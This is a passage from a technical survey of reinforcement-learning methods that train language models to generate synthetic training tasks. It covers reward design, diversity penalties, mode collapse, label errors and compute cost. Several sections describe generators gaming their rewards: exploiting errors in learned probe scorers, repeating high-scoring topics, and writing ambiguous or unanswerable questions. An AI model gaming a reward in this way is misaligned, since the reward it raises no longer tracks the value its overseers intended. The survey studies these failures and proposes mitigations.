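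The probes were weak classifiers, with balanced accuracy between 0.59 and 0.66, where guessing gives 0.5. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to suitable and unsuitable tasks. A weak signal can still guide a generator because many of its errors average out over thousands of tasks. The final evaluation used the learner's attempts rather than the probes' predictions.

| Tasks | Learner's parameters | Suitable before | Suitable after |
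|---|---|---|---|
| Code induction | 3 billion | 10.1% | 20.0% |
| Code induction | 7 billion | 5.3% | 12.6% |
| Mathematics | 3 billion | 24.7% | 41.9% |
| Mathematics | 7 billion | 16.6% | 27.9% |
| Bugs, projects used in training | 27 billion | 21.8% | 26.6% |
| Bugs, new projects | 27 billion | 9.8% | 19.6% |

The mathematics figures count only problems on which four answers from two other models agreed. For code induction, part of the rise in suitable tasks comes from fewer broken tasks. With the smaller learner, the share of valid tasks rose from 67% to 91%. Among valid tasks, the suitable share rose from 15% to 22%, a smaller improvement than the doubling in the table. The generator also concentrated on fewer topics.

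For comparison, Wolf and colleagues trained a generator on the true label, with the learner attempting each task eight times. This took 53,664 attempts, compared with 22,592 for PROPEL's initial pool, and only 14.0% of the resulting tasks were suitable. Nearly all of that gain came from more tasks being valid, since the suitable share of valid tasks stayed at about 15%.

The true label may have worked less well as a reward than the probe's imperfect prediction of it because the label gives many tasks in a group the same reward. GRPO compared four tasks at a time, and if 10% of tasks are suitable, 66% of groups contain none. In those groups, the true label only separates valid tasks from invalid ones, while the probe gives every valid task a different score.

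The probe also worked for generators from other model families. With Mistral-7B as the generator and no change to the probe, the share of suitable questions rose from 5.2% to 9.6% for code induction and from 7.4% to 26.4% for mathematics. With Phi-3.5-mini, the improvement on code induction was smaller.

The software result is the least certain. It comes from one training run, and the percentages for new projects are based on 6 of 61 bugs before training and 29 of 148 after. The share of bugs the learner always repaired fell from 72% to 20%, but the share it never repaired rose from 18% to 61%. PROPEL mostly taught the generator to write harder bugs, and those that were too hard outnumbered the suitable ones three to one.

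Wolf and colleagues do not show that training on PROPEL's tasks improves a learner. They mention bugs set aside for fine-tuning a learner but report no results from that fine-tuning. Their experiments use a fixed learner, but one in training would soon outgrow the band the probe was built for.

One of their examples shows that a suitable solve rate is not enough. The program sorts a list of numbers, computes a running total and returns the last value, which is the sum of the list. The learner solved this task in two of eight attempts, so it counts as suitable, although a correct solution needs only Python's built-in `sum` function.

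## When the reward rises and the data get worse

PROPEL's roundabout program for adding up a list had a suitable solve rate but little training value. A generator can also raise its reward without writing better data by repeating a few kinds of text that score well, or by making questions harder through ambiguity or mistakes. If a trained model gives the scores, the generator can exploit that model's errors too.

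### Full reward for the second copy

Let $G(S)$ be the learner's gain from training on a set of texts $S$. Adding text $x$ changes the gain by $G(S \cup \{x\}) - G(S)$, which usually shrinks as $S$ fills with texts similar to $x$. A reward that scores each text separately does not depend on $S$, so it stays at roughly $G(\{x\})$.

Suppose training on one review with a double negative corrects 10 of the learner's errors, a second such review corrects 3 more, and a third corrects 1 more, while a sarcastic review corrects 6 different errors. If each review is scored on its own, three reviews with double negatives score 30 in total, and two of them plus the sarcastic review score 26. But the first set corrects 14 errors and the second corrects 19, so the worse set gets the higher reward. A reward for the whole set, such as SOAR's, avoids this mistake within the set.

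R-Zero keeps separate rewards and subtracts a penalty for similarity. Huang and colleagues compare all questions in a batch by BLEU, the measure of shared word sequences, and group those whose distance (1 minus BLEU) is below 0.5. With $C$ for a question's group and $B$ for the number of questions in the batch, the reward is

$$r = \max\left(0,\ 1 - 2\left|\hat{p} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| - \frac{|C|}{B}\right).$$

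If 32 of 128 questions form one group, each loses 0.25, while a question unlike any other loses less than 0.01.

Without the penalty, the 4-billion-parameter learner averaged 45.76 in mathematics, against 49.07 with the full method. Some of that gap may come from running fewer rounds, because the companion test without the difficulty filter seems to have stopped after the first. Compared with the full method's first-round score of 48.06, removing the penalty lowered the average by 2.3 points, still more than three times the loss from removing the filter.

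### Repetition that the penalty misses

The penalty compares only the wording of questions, and only within one batch. In *R-Diverse* (2026), Li, He and colleagues found that both limits matter. As R-Zero trained, its penalty fell, as if the questions were becoming more varied. But new questions increasingly resembled those from earlier rounds, and questions within a round increasingly called for the same reasoning.

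GPT-4o judged whether each new question was equivalent to any of the three nearest earlier questions. In R-Zero, the share of these duplicates rose from 71% to 84%. Some of this rise would occur even if the generator never changed, because the pool of earlier questions grows every round, which makes a match easier to find.

Li and colleagues keep R-Zero's loop and add a memory of all questions that passed the difficulty filter in earlier rounds. A new question pays for its highest similarity to any question in memory, $s_{\max}$, and for its average similarity to all of them, $s_{\text{mean}}$:

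$$P = \tfrac{1}{2}\max(0,\ s_{\max} - 0.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}\max(0,\ s_{\text{mean}} - 0.25).$$

The first term discourages copying one old question, and the second discourages returning to a crowded area, even with a question that has no close match. For example, a question with a highest similarity of 0.8 and an average of 0.35 loses $0.15 + 0.05 = 0.2$, which is large given that the difficulty part of the reward is at most 0.5 in this version.

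To measure how similar the reasoning in two questions is, a coding model translates each question into a short Python function with generic variable names. A second model turns each function into a vector, and the similarity is the cosine between the two vectors. A puzzle about counting chickens and rabbits from their heads and legs shares few words with one about vehicles and wheels, but both become nearly the same program. Old questions make up 30% of the learner's training set so that it does not forget them as the topics shift.

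The table shows the effect of removing parts of the method on the mathematics average of the 4-billion-parameter learner.

| Version | Average |
|---|---|
| Full method | 52.59 |
| No practice on old questions | 51.18 |
| No penalty for similarity to old questions | 49.88 |
| No memory at all | 49.62 |
| No skill-based similarity | 50.50 |

The memory penalty matters most, and its two terms contribute about equally, since removing either one costs 2 points.

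After three rounds, the full R-Diverse method led R-Zero by only 1.6 points, 50.68 to 49.07. By the fifth round, R-Zero had fallen to 42.9, almost back to the untrained model's 42.58, while R-Diverse had risen to 52.59. When the methods were run on a model with 8 billion parameters, R-Zero ended at 53.1 and R-Diverse at 56.46. Question difficulty stayed steady despite the penalties. In each round, the learner that had supplied the generator's rewards solved between 47% and 51% of a sample of the generator's questions, as judged by GPT-4o's answers.

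Repetition remained common, though the share of new questions with an equivalent among the old ones fell from 59% to 53%. The skill measure also needs questions that translate into code, so it would be of little use for film reviews.

### Rewarding rare topics

Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, rewards questions on neglected topics instead of penalising familiar ones. The system, Prism, starts from a fixed map of mathematics. It divides the training problems of the MATH collection into 128 clusters by meaning and assigns each generated question to the nearest cluster. A running count $n_c$ records how often the generator has recently visited cluster $c$, and it carries over from one round to the next. With $\bar{n}$ for the average count, the reward is

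$$r = g(p)\left(1 + 5\,e^{-n_c/\bar{n}}\right), \qquad g(p) = 1 - \frac{|p - 0.75|}{0.4} \ \text{ for } 0.5 \leq p \leq 0.9,$$

and $g(p) = 0$ for any other solve rate $p$, which Prism estimates from agreement with the majority answer.

A question with a solve rate of 0.75 gets a reward of 6 in a cluster the generator has never visited, 2.84 in one with an average count, and about 1 in one with ten times the average. A question with a solve rate of 0.4 gets no reward in any cluster. Because the reward multiplies difficulty by novelty, the generator can't get the novelty bonus for strange questions that nobody can answer. But within the range of solve rates that are rewarded, the bonus can outweigh difficulty. A question at the lower edge of that range, with a solve rate of 0.5, gets 2.25 in an empty cluster, which is more than an ideal question gets in a crowded one.

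| Generator | Clusters in use | Share of questions in the ten largest |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 89 | 61.2% |
| R-Zero | 65 | 79.5% |
| Prism | 107 | 42.4% |

R-Zero's training made the generator's questions less varied. One cluster held 951 questions, nearly 50 times the mean, almost all asking for the smallest exponent at which one polynomial is divisible by another. Prism's improvement partly follows from its design, since the table uses the same clusters as the reward. Mishra acknowledges that an independent measure would be better evidence.

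The benefit to the learner is less certain. Prism also starts each round's generator from the latest learner instead of the previous generator. On MATH-500, a test of 500 problems, the scores were:

| | Generator from previous generator | Generator from latest learner |
|---|---|---|
| Without topic reward | 79.60 | 79.12 |
| With topic reward | 80.46 | 81.02 |

The gain is about four problems from the topic reward alone and seven from both changes together. Mishra reports no repeated runs. Changing the bonus factor from 5 to 1 lowered the score to 78.32, and changing it to 8 lowered the score to 78.80, both below R-Zero's. The rows without the topic reward seem to use R-Zero's original difficulty curve. If so, some of the gain could come from aiming at easier questions.

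Prism scored between 1 and 4 points higher than R-Zero on each of seven mathematics tests. Mishra describes the R-Zero baseline as a new run under identical conditions, but all seven of its scores equal those that Huang and colleagues published. If the baseline is the published run, the two systems also differed in the number of rounds and the learner's training. R-Diverse's five-round comparison is therefore better evidence that variety helps the learner. Prism's cluster counts show more clearly how the output of R-Zero's generator became less varied.

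### Why a KL penalty does not guarantee variety

R-Zero's generator narrowed even though its training included a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that such a penalty prevents collapse, in the sense that every output the starting model could produce keeps a probability above zero. This is a weak guarantee, because a probability of one in a trillion satisfies it.

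GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, calculate how uneven the best policy can be. That policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta}$, so for any two texts

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(x_1)}{\pi^*(x_2)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_2)} + \frac{R(x_1) - R(x_2)}{\beta}.$$

Small differences in reward therefore become very large differences in probability. If the starting model assigns two texts the same probability and their rewards differ by 0.1, the text with the higher reward becomes more than $10^{43}$ times as likely with $\beta = 0.001$, a common setting.

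R-Zero uses $\beta = 0.01$, and one more matching answer out of ten can raise a question's difficulty reward from 0.8 to 1. Taken literally, the formula makes the question with the higher reward $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, times as likely as the other. The penalty therefore does not make a varied set of questions the optimum, though R-Zero stops far short of that optimum because its generator takes only five updates per round and GRPO rescales the rewards.

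When two texts have equal rewards, the second term is zero and only the starting model's preference remains. If that model writes polynomial questions 50 times as often as geometry questions with the same reward, the best policy does too, whatever the value of $\beta$. A stronger penalty can preserve the starting model's variety, though it lowers the reward, but it can't make a rare topic more common relative to a common topic with the same reward.

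In the PROPEL experiments, Wolf and colleagues found that weaker penalties produced more tasks of suitable difficulty but also concentrated the tasks more on one topic. In mathematics, a run with $\beta = 0.02$ collapsed completely, and they settled on 0.1.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the reward itself. For every text above a quality threshold, they replace the reward with

$$R(z) + \beta\left(\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\right),$$

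where $z$ is a good text that the starting model finds likely. Substituting this into the formula for the best policy cancels $\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)$, so all good texts become equally probable. In tests with language models and with models that design molecules, the change improved variety without lowering quality.

Giving each text equal probability is not quite the right goal for training data. If a polynomial problem has a thousand good phrasings and a geometry problem has ten, the polynomial problem still appears a hundred times as often. Prism addresses this by using clusters to count kinds of question instead of individual texts. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more general version of the idea. It traces the collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, which a KL penalty counteracts but does not change. Its method divides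 each outcome's reward by that outcome's current probability, so that outcomes end up with probabilities proportional to their rewards. Neither this method nor that of GX-Chen and colleagues has a reported test on a generator of training text.

### Hard questions and faulty questions

Varied questions can still have wrong answers. R-Zero labels each question with the learner's most common answer. Huang and colleagues checked these labels against the answers of stronger models. The table shows the percentage of correct labels, first for R-Zero's two separate models and then for a version in which one model both writes and answers the questions.

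| Round | Separate models, checked by GPT-4o | Separate models, checked by Gemini | One shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.0 | 71.0 | 63.4 |
| 2 | 69.0 | 56.2 | 46.6 |
| 3 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 32.6 |
| 4 | – | 42.2 | 33.8 |

The error rate rose in both checks, though its level differed between them. By the third round, between 37% and 51% of the labels were wrong, even though the learner had improved.

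Wrong labels do not fully explain why R-Zero eventually gets worse. Label accuracy fell at nearly the same rate for learners with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, but the smallest began to decline when 71% of its labels were right, while the largest kept improving until only 49% were right. Huang and colleagues suspect that loss of variety and the amplification of the model's own biases also contribute.

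The accuracy declines because R-Zero's difficulty reward can be as high for an ambiguous question as for a clear but difficult one. For example, the question "In how many ways can four people sit at a table?" has the answer 24 if the chairs are numbered, and 6 if the table is round and only the order matters. A learner that picks each reading half the time and never miscalculates will give each answer about half the time. The reward is then at its maximum, as it is for a clear question that the learner gets right half the time. Asking the learner a thousand times would measure the 50% more precisely, but it would not show whether ambiguity or difficulty caused it.

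Some questions have no answer. Mishra prints near-identical R-Zero questions, including one about the smallest positive $n$ for which $x^n + 1$ is divisible by $x^2 + x + 1$. No such $n$ exists, because the roots of $x^2 + x + 1$ are cube roots of 1, and their powers never equal −1. A majority vote will still produce a label if enough attempts give the same number.

R-Zero's filter removes questions on which the learner's answers agree too little, but it doesn't remove the seating question. High agreement doesn't prove an answer correct either, because the learner may make the same mistake every time. Telling hard questions from faulty ones requires information from outside the learner.

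For code, running the program gives a correct answer but does not show whether the task is clear. In an induction task, several programs may fit the visible input–output pairs, so a low solve rate can mean that the examples did not determine the rule.

For mathematics, Wolf and colleagues relied on four matching answers from two other models. If each answer to the seating question follows one of the two readings at random, all four match only one time in eight. The check is also hard to pass when the question is difficult. If each answer independently has a 70% chance of being right, all four are right on only 24% of questions. Errors that both models share can still pass.

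Real questions can also serve as anchors. In *D2Evo*, the generator starts from a real question of medium difficulty and its worked solution. Zhang and colleagues compared majority-vote labels for the resulting questions with answers from GPT-5.2. For the 4-billion-parameter model, agreement was 33.7% with an untrained generator and 64.5%, 70.8% and 76.5% after the three rounds. The questions became harder over the same rounds, so harder questions do not necessarily get worse labels. The final learner supplied the votes for all three rounds, so the rise reflects better questions rather than a better learner. The figures are hard to compare directly with R-Zero's because each round's own learner voted there.

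Choosing anchors at random instead of by difficulty lowered the mathematics average from 51.35 to 49.22. Even in the last round, almost a quarter of the majority votes disagreed with GPT-5.2, so the system still needed its separate check of the labels.

### Exploiting a learned scorer

PROPEL uses a probe, a small classifier, in place of the learner's attempts. The probe makes many errors, and training pushes the generator toward whatever the probe scores too highly.

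Training the generator against one fixed probe for the 3-billion-parameter learner raised the share of its code tasks about sorting and ordering from 32% to 74%. The learner's real attempts confirmed that the share of suitable tasks had doubled, so the generator was not purely exploiting the probe. But most of the suitable tasks were about sorting and ordering, as were many that only the probe rated as suitable.

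Wolf and colleagues tried to limit this by training against two probes and using the lower score,

$$R(x) = \min\left(\ell_1(x),\ \ell_2(x)\right),$$

for every valid task. A task that scores 3 with one probe and −1 with the other earns −1, so the generator profits only from errors that both probes make. In a second repair, they collected valid tasks that the first probe had wrongly rated as suitable, trained a new probe to reject them, and again used the lower of the two scores. The table shows the results for code tasks, with the share of the most common topic beside the share of suitable tasks.

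| Reward | Suitable, 3B learner | Main topic, 3B learner | Suitable, 7B learner | Main topic, 7B learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained generator | 10.1% | 31.8% | 5.3% | 29.3% |
| One probe | 20.0% | 73.5% | 12.6% | 67.4% |
| Lower of two probes | 17.3% | 68.5% | 9.8% | 53.5% |
| Probe plus probe trained on its errors | 15.3% | 32.1% | – | – |

Using the lower score lost between a quarter and two fifths of the gain in suitable tasks. It clearly reduced concentration only for the larger learner, since the 5-point difference for the smaller one is well within the variation between runs. The wording of the tasks became almost as varied as before training, but more than two thirds of the tasks still had the same topic. R-Zero's word-based penalty also misses tasks that share a topic but differ in wording, and a count of repeated phrases would have missed the problem here.

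In a single run, the probe trained on errors returned the main topic to its original share and kept about half of the gain. When Wolf and colleagues used that new probe as the only reward, the generator switched from sorting to very easy string manipulation. Nearly every valid task then had the same topic, the learner solved 89% of all the tasks on every attempt, and only 1.8% were suitable. This kind of drift can happen with any fixed scorer. Finding a probe's errors also requires new attempts by the learner, which the probe was meant to avoid.

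## Cost, noise and instability with large pretrained models

PROPEL uses a probe because basing every reward on live attempts by a large model would take too much compute. The compute needed for each reward limits how many rewards a generator gets, and so how much of their noise it can average out.

### What one reward costs

Most reinforcement learning on language models uses rewards that take little compute. A reward model trained on human preferences processes each text once, and a checker for mathematics may only have to match a string. SEAL instead fine-tunes and tests a model to compute each reward, and Zweiger and colleagues report that one evaluation takes 30 to 45 seconds.

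One round of SEAL tests 5 lists for each of 50 passages and takes about 6 hours on two H100 processors, according to the paper. Each list goes through three separate fine-tuning runs, so a round has 750 runs at about 29 seconds each. Counting only one evaluation of 30 to 45 seconds per list gives 2.1 to 3.1 hours, which is too low. Two rounds took about 24 processor-hours, or 14 processor-minutes for each of the 100 winning lists used to train the generator.

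This is feasible only because the generator saw so few lists. A run as long as SOAR's, with 200 updates and 256 outputs per update, would need 51,200 evaluations. At 30 seconds each, they would take about 18 days, even with no evaluation repeated. In the puzzle experiment, Zweiger and colleagues also capped the number of training steps to save time, so the generator learned to choose settings that were fast as well as effective.

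The Dataset Policy Gradient spreads the computation over many texts. In the QR-code experiment, Thrush and colleagues used 98,304 texts for each update of the generator, or 19.7 million texts and up to 2.5 billion tokens in total. Scoring one update's texts individually at SEAL's speed would take 34 days, whereas the metagradient scores them all with one training run and one backward calculation. Even so, the experiment required so much computation that Thrush and colleagues could run it only once. They also had to choose between a larger learner and a longer inner loop, so GPT-2 trained for up to 96 steps and Llama 3.2 for one.

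An attempt at a hard task can take longer than a short training run. Wolf and colleagues' comparison run with live rewards needed 53,664 attempts at short programs. If each attempt had been a 20-minute software repair, together they would have taken about two years of computing.

PROPEL's saving is less clear than the published comparison suggests. Its figure of 22,592 advance attempts equals eight attempts at each of 2,824 tasks, which is exactly 80% of the 3,530 tasks in the probe's balanced dataset. The figure therefore seems to cover only the tasks used to fit the probe, leaving out those reserved for checking it and the surplus unsuitable tasks that Wolf and colleagues discarded to balance the two classes. Only about 15% of the untrained generator's valid tasks were suitable, so finding the dataset's 1,765 suitable tasks probably took more than 90,000 attempts at more than 11,000 tasks.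 If so, a single PROPEL run uses more attempts than live training, and PROPEL saves attempts only when the probe is reused, as Wolf and colleagues did for repeated runs and for two other families of generator.

### One reward for a thousand examples

Some methods save computation by giving a whole dataset one reward, but such a reward says little about any single example. Suppose $n$ examples have independent effects $e_1, \dots, e_n$ on the learner, each with variance $\sigma^2$, and the reward is their sum $R$. The covariance of $e_i$ with $R$ is $\sigma^2$, and the variance of $R$ is $n\sigma^2$, so the correlation is

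$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma \cdot \sigma\sqrt{n}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

With 1,000 examples the correlation is about 0.03, so one example accounts for a thousandth of the variation in the reward. The last column of the table shows how many different datasets one would have to score, about $4n$, for the correlation to be two standard errors above zero.

| Examples that share a reward | Correlation with the reward | Datasets needed |
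|---|---|---|
| 32 (EpiGen) | 0.18 | 128 |
| 64 (SOAR) | 0.13 | 256 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 4,000 |
| 2,000 (Yoon and colleagues' selector) | 0.02 | 8,000 |

Repeating the learner's training on the same dataset helps only a little. If each run adds measurement noise with variance $\tau^2$, averaging $m$ runs gives a correlation of

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n\sigma^2 + \tau^2/m}}.$$

Increasing the number of runs $m$ reduces $\tau^2/m$ but doesn't change $n\sigma^2$. SEAL's three runs per list and SOAR's four per set therefore make the score for the whole list or set more reliable, but they don't identify which line or problem was responsible for it.

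Assuming independent effects is too pessimistic when the texts in a set have something in common. If every pair of effects has a correlation of 0.1, each effect's correlation with the sum of 1,000 effects rises from 0.03 to 0.32. A generator can therefore learn from a shared reward to favor properties that vary between sets, such as greater length. A shared reward works much less well for finding a few useful texts in an otherwise ordinary set.

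This may be why Thrush and colleagues' generator did not learn another language when each dataset received a single reward. They split each update's texts into several smaller datasets to get more rewards, but a run of 120 updates with four datasets each still produces only 480 rewards. All the articles were in English, so the datasets probably differed very little in how much they helped with Spanish.

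Rewarding each text separately avoids sharing one reward among several texts, but the rewards must vary enough to rank the texts the generator writes. Wolf and colleagues measured this variance for each probe before training and report that it tracked the eventual gain more closely than the probe's accuracy did, though this holds only loosely. The probes for code tasks had the highest variances, 0.116 and 0.145, and roughly doubled the share of suitable tasks. But the probe with the lowest variance, 0.008, produced the largest rise in percentage points, on mathematics problems for the smaller learner.

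### Thousands of choices for every token

When a whole text receives a single reward, it is similarly unclear which tokens contributed to it. If a review of 100 tokens scores well, REINFORCE makes all 100 token choices more likely, including every "the" and the final full stop. If the choices affected the reward equally and independently, each would have a correlation of 0.1 with it.

In real text, a few token choices matter far more than the rest. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared a 4-billion-parameter model before and after GRPO training on mathematics. They let the original model write each answer, but wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, they inserted the trained model's choice. On 120 competition problems, these insertions made up about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. An update that weights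 all tokens equally therefore puts most of its weight on tokens that make little difference, and their random variation adds noise.

A language model also chooses each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, while a selector only decides whether to keep or drop an example. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows about $10^{448}$ texts of 100 tokens, and training samples only a tiny fraction of them.

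SeqGAN scores extra completions for each token, which is practical when the scorer is a small discriminator. If each score requires fine-tuning a learner, even one completion per position would mean about 200 fine-tuning runs for a 200-token list instead of one. PPO's value model avoids the extra completions, but it would have to learn from a few hundred noisy scores to predict the result of a later training run from a partial list.

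A pretrained model gives almost all its probability to a few plausible tokens at each step, which makes the search feasible but also limits what training can discover.

### Translation systems as an early warning

An early study in machine translation suggested that reinforcement learning can be very slow to promote a token that the pretrained model ranks low. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, simulated the choice of one token from a vocabulary of 30,715, with starting probabilities from a real translation model. The best token earned a reward of 2, the ten initially most likely tokens earned 1, and all others earned 0. REINFORCE made the best token the most likely one within 100,000 steps only if it had started in second place. If it started below fourth place, its probability hardly rose even after a million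 steps. In their real translation system, when the correct token was not the model's first choice, it ranked fourth or lower about half the time.

They then trained the full system to translate from German to English, and its BLEU score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they gave every translation a reward of 1, regardless of quality, the score rose to 30.72. With a constant reward, the updates average to zero, but each one makes the token just drawn more likely to be drawn again. Probability therefore concentrates on the tokens that are already most likely, which can raise BLEU even though the reward contains no information.

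In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) asked whether this was true in general. They used reinforcement learning on one collection of translated talks, starting either from a model already trained on that collection or from one pretrained on other text. The table shows BLEU scores. Minimum risk training, a related method, compares five translations of each sentence.

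| Training | Familiar text | New text |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| REINFORCE | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| REINFORCE with average-reward baseline | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training | 34.68 | 27.08 |
| Supervised training on reference translations | – | 29.38 |

No reward made much difference on familiar text, because the model had little left to learn. On new text, informative rewards raised scores by as much as 6.7 points, while a constant reward gave no improvement. The baseline alone added almost 2 points. Kiegeland and Kreutzer also found that training could move correct tokens up from low ranks, especially when it sampled more widely. But they warn that all these methods would fail if training started from a random model, because none of its translations would earn any reward.

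### New abilities or likelier answers?

The same dispute continues for language models that learn to solve problems. Researchers usually investigate it with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If training only makes existing solutions more likely, pass@1 should rise, while pass@k for large $k$ should stay the same or fall.

Several results from 2026 fit that pattern. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* reports that GRPO raised pass@1 on the competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. Making the original model begin each answer with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% of that gain. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to solve 29 school mathematics problems on which its first choice had been wrong, but the untrained model had solved each at least once in 64 attempts. *What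 Broke & Why* concludes from tests of a 14-billion-parameter model that such training "does not expand" what a model can do. Pass@1 rose by 2.1 points, while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. That fall may be a single problem, since the figures match 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30.

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment that controlled what the model knew beforehand. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) invented an arithmetic with 11 renamed numbers. Some problems asked for the result of a series of operations, which suits working forwards. Others gave the result and asked for the starting number, which suits working backwards. They taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model one or both methods on problems of two to five steps, then trained it with GRPO on problems of six to nine steps.

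After supervised training, all versions solved about 80% of the short problems. On the longer ones, reinforcement learning raised the model trained on both methods to at least 95%, mostly because it learned which method suited which problem. The model trained only on the forward method stalled at about 60%, and the one trained only on the backward method at about 50%. Neither learned the missing method. Reinforcement learning improved a model's use of methods it already had, but only when the new problems were harder than those in supervised training.

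Other work suggests that reinforcement learning can do more than make a model's existing answers more likely. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning straight from a pretraining checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When the model had first been trained on worked solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning mostly made existing answers more likely. *KARL* (2026) trained an agent for knowledge tasks, and after three rounds its best score in two attempts exceeded the starting model's best in 16. The starting model might still catch up given hundreds of attempts, but an improvement of that size matters in practice whether or not it counts as a new ability.

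The two sides agree that in standard training, a model learns nothing from a problem if none of its attempts are correct, which is the limit that led to SOAR. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also stresses this limit. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a proof of it for a whole family of algorithms, along with a finding that learning from a stronger teacher does raise pass@k.

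These experiments trained models to answer questions, but the sampling limit also applies to models that write training text. Suppose one in 10,000 texts from the starting model is unusually helpful. SOAR's 51,200 samples would include about five such texts, while SEAL's 500 lists would have about a 5% chance of including any.

A reward for partial progress can loosen this limit. Such a reward probably explains how Thrush and colleagues' generator reached its target identifier, one of about $10^{38}$ possible strings, when a reward for exact matches would have been zero every time. A generator's reach therefore depends on the reward as well as the starting model. SEAL's score comes from only five questions, so it can reflect little partial progress.

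### Why a changing learner makes old rewards stale

In SEAL, one model is both generator and learner, so each update of the generator also changes the model whose improvement is the reward. If $R(x, \theta)$ is the reward when a model with parameters $\theta$ trains on text $x$, the gradient of expected reward has two terms:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(x, \theta)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta R(x, \theta)\right].$$

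The first term is the usual REINFORCE update. The second term describes how changing the model changes what it gains from the same text. SEAL ignores the second term because it can't differentiate the reward.

Reusing old texts causes a further error. PPO's ratio $\rho$ corrects for the generator's new probability of writing a text, but nothing corrects the reward, which still measures the text's value to the old learner. In the film review example, review B earned 0.8 because it taught the learner about negation. Once the learner has mastered negation, B might be worth 0.1, below A's 0.2 and C's 0.4, yet an update with the old rewards would keep making B more likely. If all three values fell by the same amount, subtracting the baseline would cancel the change, so old rewards cause this error only when the texts' values change relative to one another.

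SEAL scores new lists with the current model, yet PPO and GRPO were still unstable. Zweiger and colleagues do not explain why, but noise is one plausible cause, since each list's score is based on about 15 answers (five questions in each of three runs). Suppose four lists get 9 answers right and the fifth gets 10 by chance. GRPO divides each score's difference from the mean by the standard deviation, which is tiny here, so the fifth list gets an advantage of +2 and the others get −0.5. Filtered fine-tuning would also choose the fifth list, but it would not push the model away from the other four.

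Several later systems trained their generators with GRPO, and most kept the learner fixed during that training. Thrush and colleagues start each update from a fresh copy of the learner, so a text's value does not depend on what the learner saw in earlier rounds. *Ask to Distill* scores questions with a frozen learner, R-Zero freezes its learner during each round of generator training, and PROPEL also uses a fixed learner.

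These systems also give each text its own reward and sample far more texts than SEAL does. The QR-code experiment used no KL penalty, but PROPEL's mathematics run collapsed when the penalty was too weak. Nobody has repeated SEAL's experiment with GRPO and a separate, frozen learner, so it is unclear which difference made training stable.

The evidence for stability is uneven. Across three runs on code tasks, PROPEL's share of suitable tasks was 20.0%, with a standard deviation of only 0.6 percentage points. Its software experiment and the QR-code experiment were each run only once.

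The learner does not have to be frozen. Absolute Zero trains one model in both roles at once, and EpiGen's learner keeps training throughout, although training the generator added little in either case. Freezing also postpones the problem, because a generator is most useful when it keeps up with an improving learner. Wolf and colleagues suggest showing the generator a record of the tasks the learner recently attempted and the results, but they regard the stability of two interdependent training processes as an open question.

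### From small learners to large ones

The cost of each reward has kept most experiments small. The table lists the sizes of the models, in billions of parameters.

| System | Generator | Learner behind the reward |
|---|---|---|
| SEAL, passages | 7 | same model |
| SEAL, puzzles | 1 | same model |
| Dataset Policy Gradient | 1 | GPT-2 or Llama 3.2 |
| SOAR | 3 | 3 |
| R-Zero | up to 8 | same size |
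| OptimSyn | 8 (rubric writer) | 8 |
| PROPEL, mathematics and code | 4 | 3 and 7 |
| PROPEL, software | 27 | 27 |

Wolf and colleagues report no results for a learner trained on PROPEL's bugs, so the largest learner that any of these systems improved is the 14-billion-parameter model in *Optimsyn*.

If a reward from a small learner predicted what helps a large one, the cost would matter much less. *Optimsyn*'s result is encouraging, but its larger learner had less than twice the parameters of the 8-billion-parameter model used for the reward. Thrush and colleagues tested transfer only between two versions of Llama 3.2. On hate speech, Jha and colleagues' larger proxy led to a worse selection than their smaller one, even though it was closer in size to the learner.

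Task difficulty seems especially unlikely to transfer unchanged from one learner to another. PROPEL's untrained generator produced only about half as large a share of suitable code tasks for the 7-billion-parameter learner as for the 3-billion-parameter one from the same family. Wolf and colleagues therefore trained a separate probe for each learner.

Text that explains or restates facts may transfer better. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) describes experiments in which language models rephrased documents without reinforcement learning. A learner with 8 billion parameters gained more from the rephrased text than one with 1 billion, which suggests that a small proxy can underestimate the benefit. However, a generator with 1 billion parameters produced no meaningful training data, so shrinking the generator to save computation could hide the effect altogether.

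A reward only needs to rank texts correctly, not predict the size of the gain. Researchers could test whether a small proxy gives the same ranking as a larger learner by training both on the same few dozen generated datasets. The experiments with SEAL, the Dataset Policy Gradient and PROPEL did not include this comparison, so it is unknown how much larger than its proxy a learner can be before the rankings diverge.

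## Simpler ways to get useful training text

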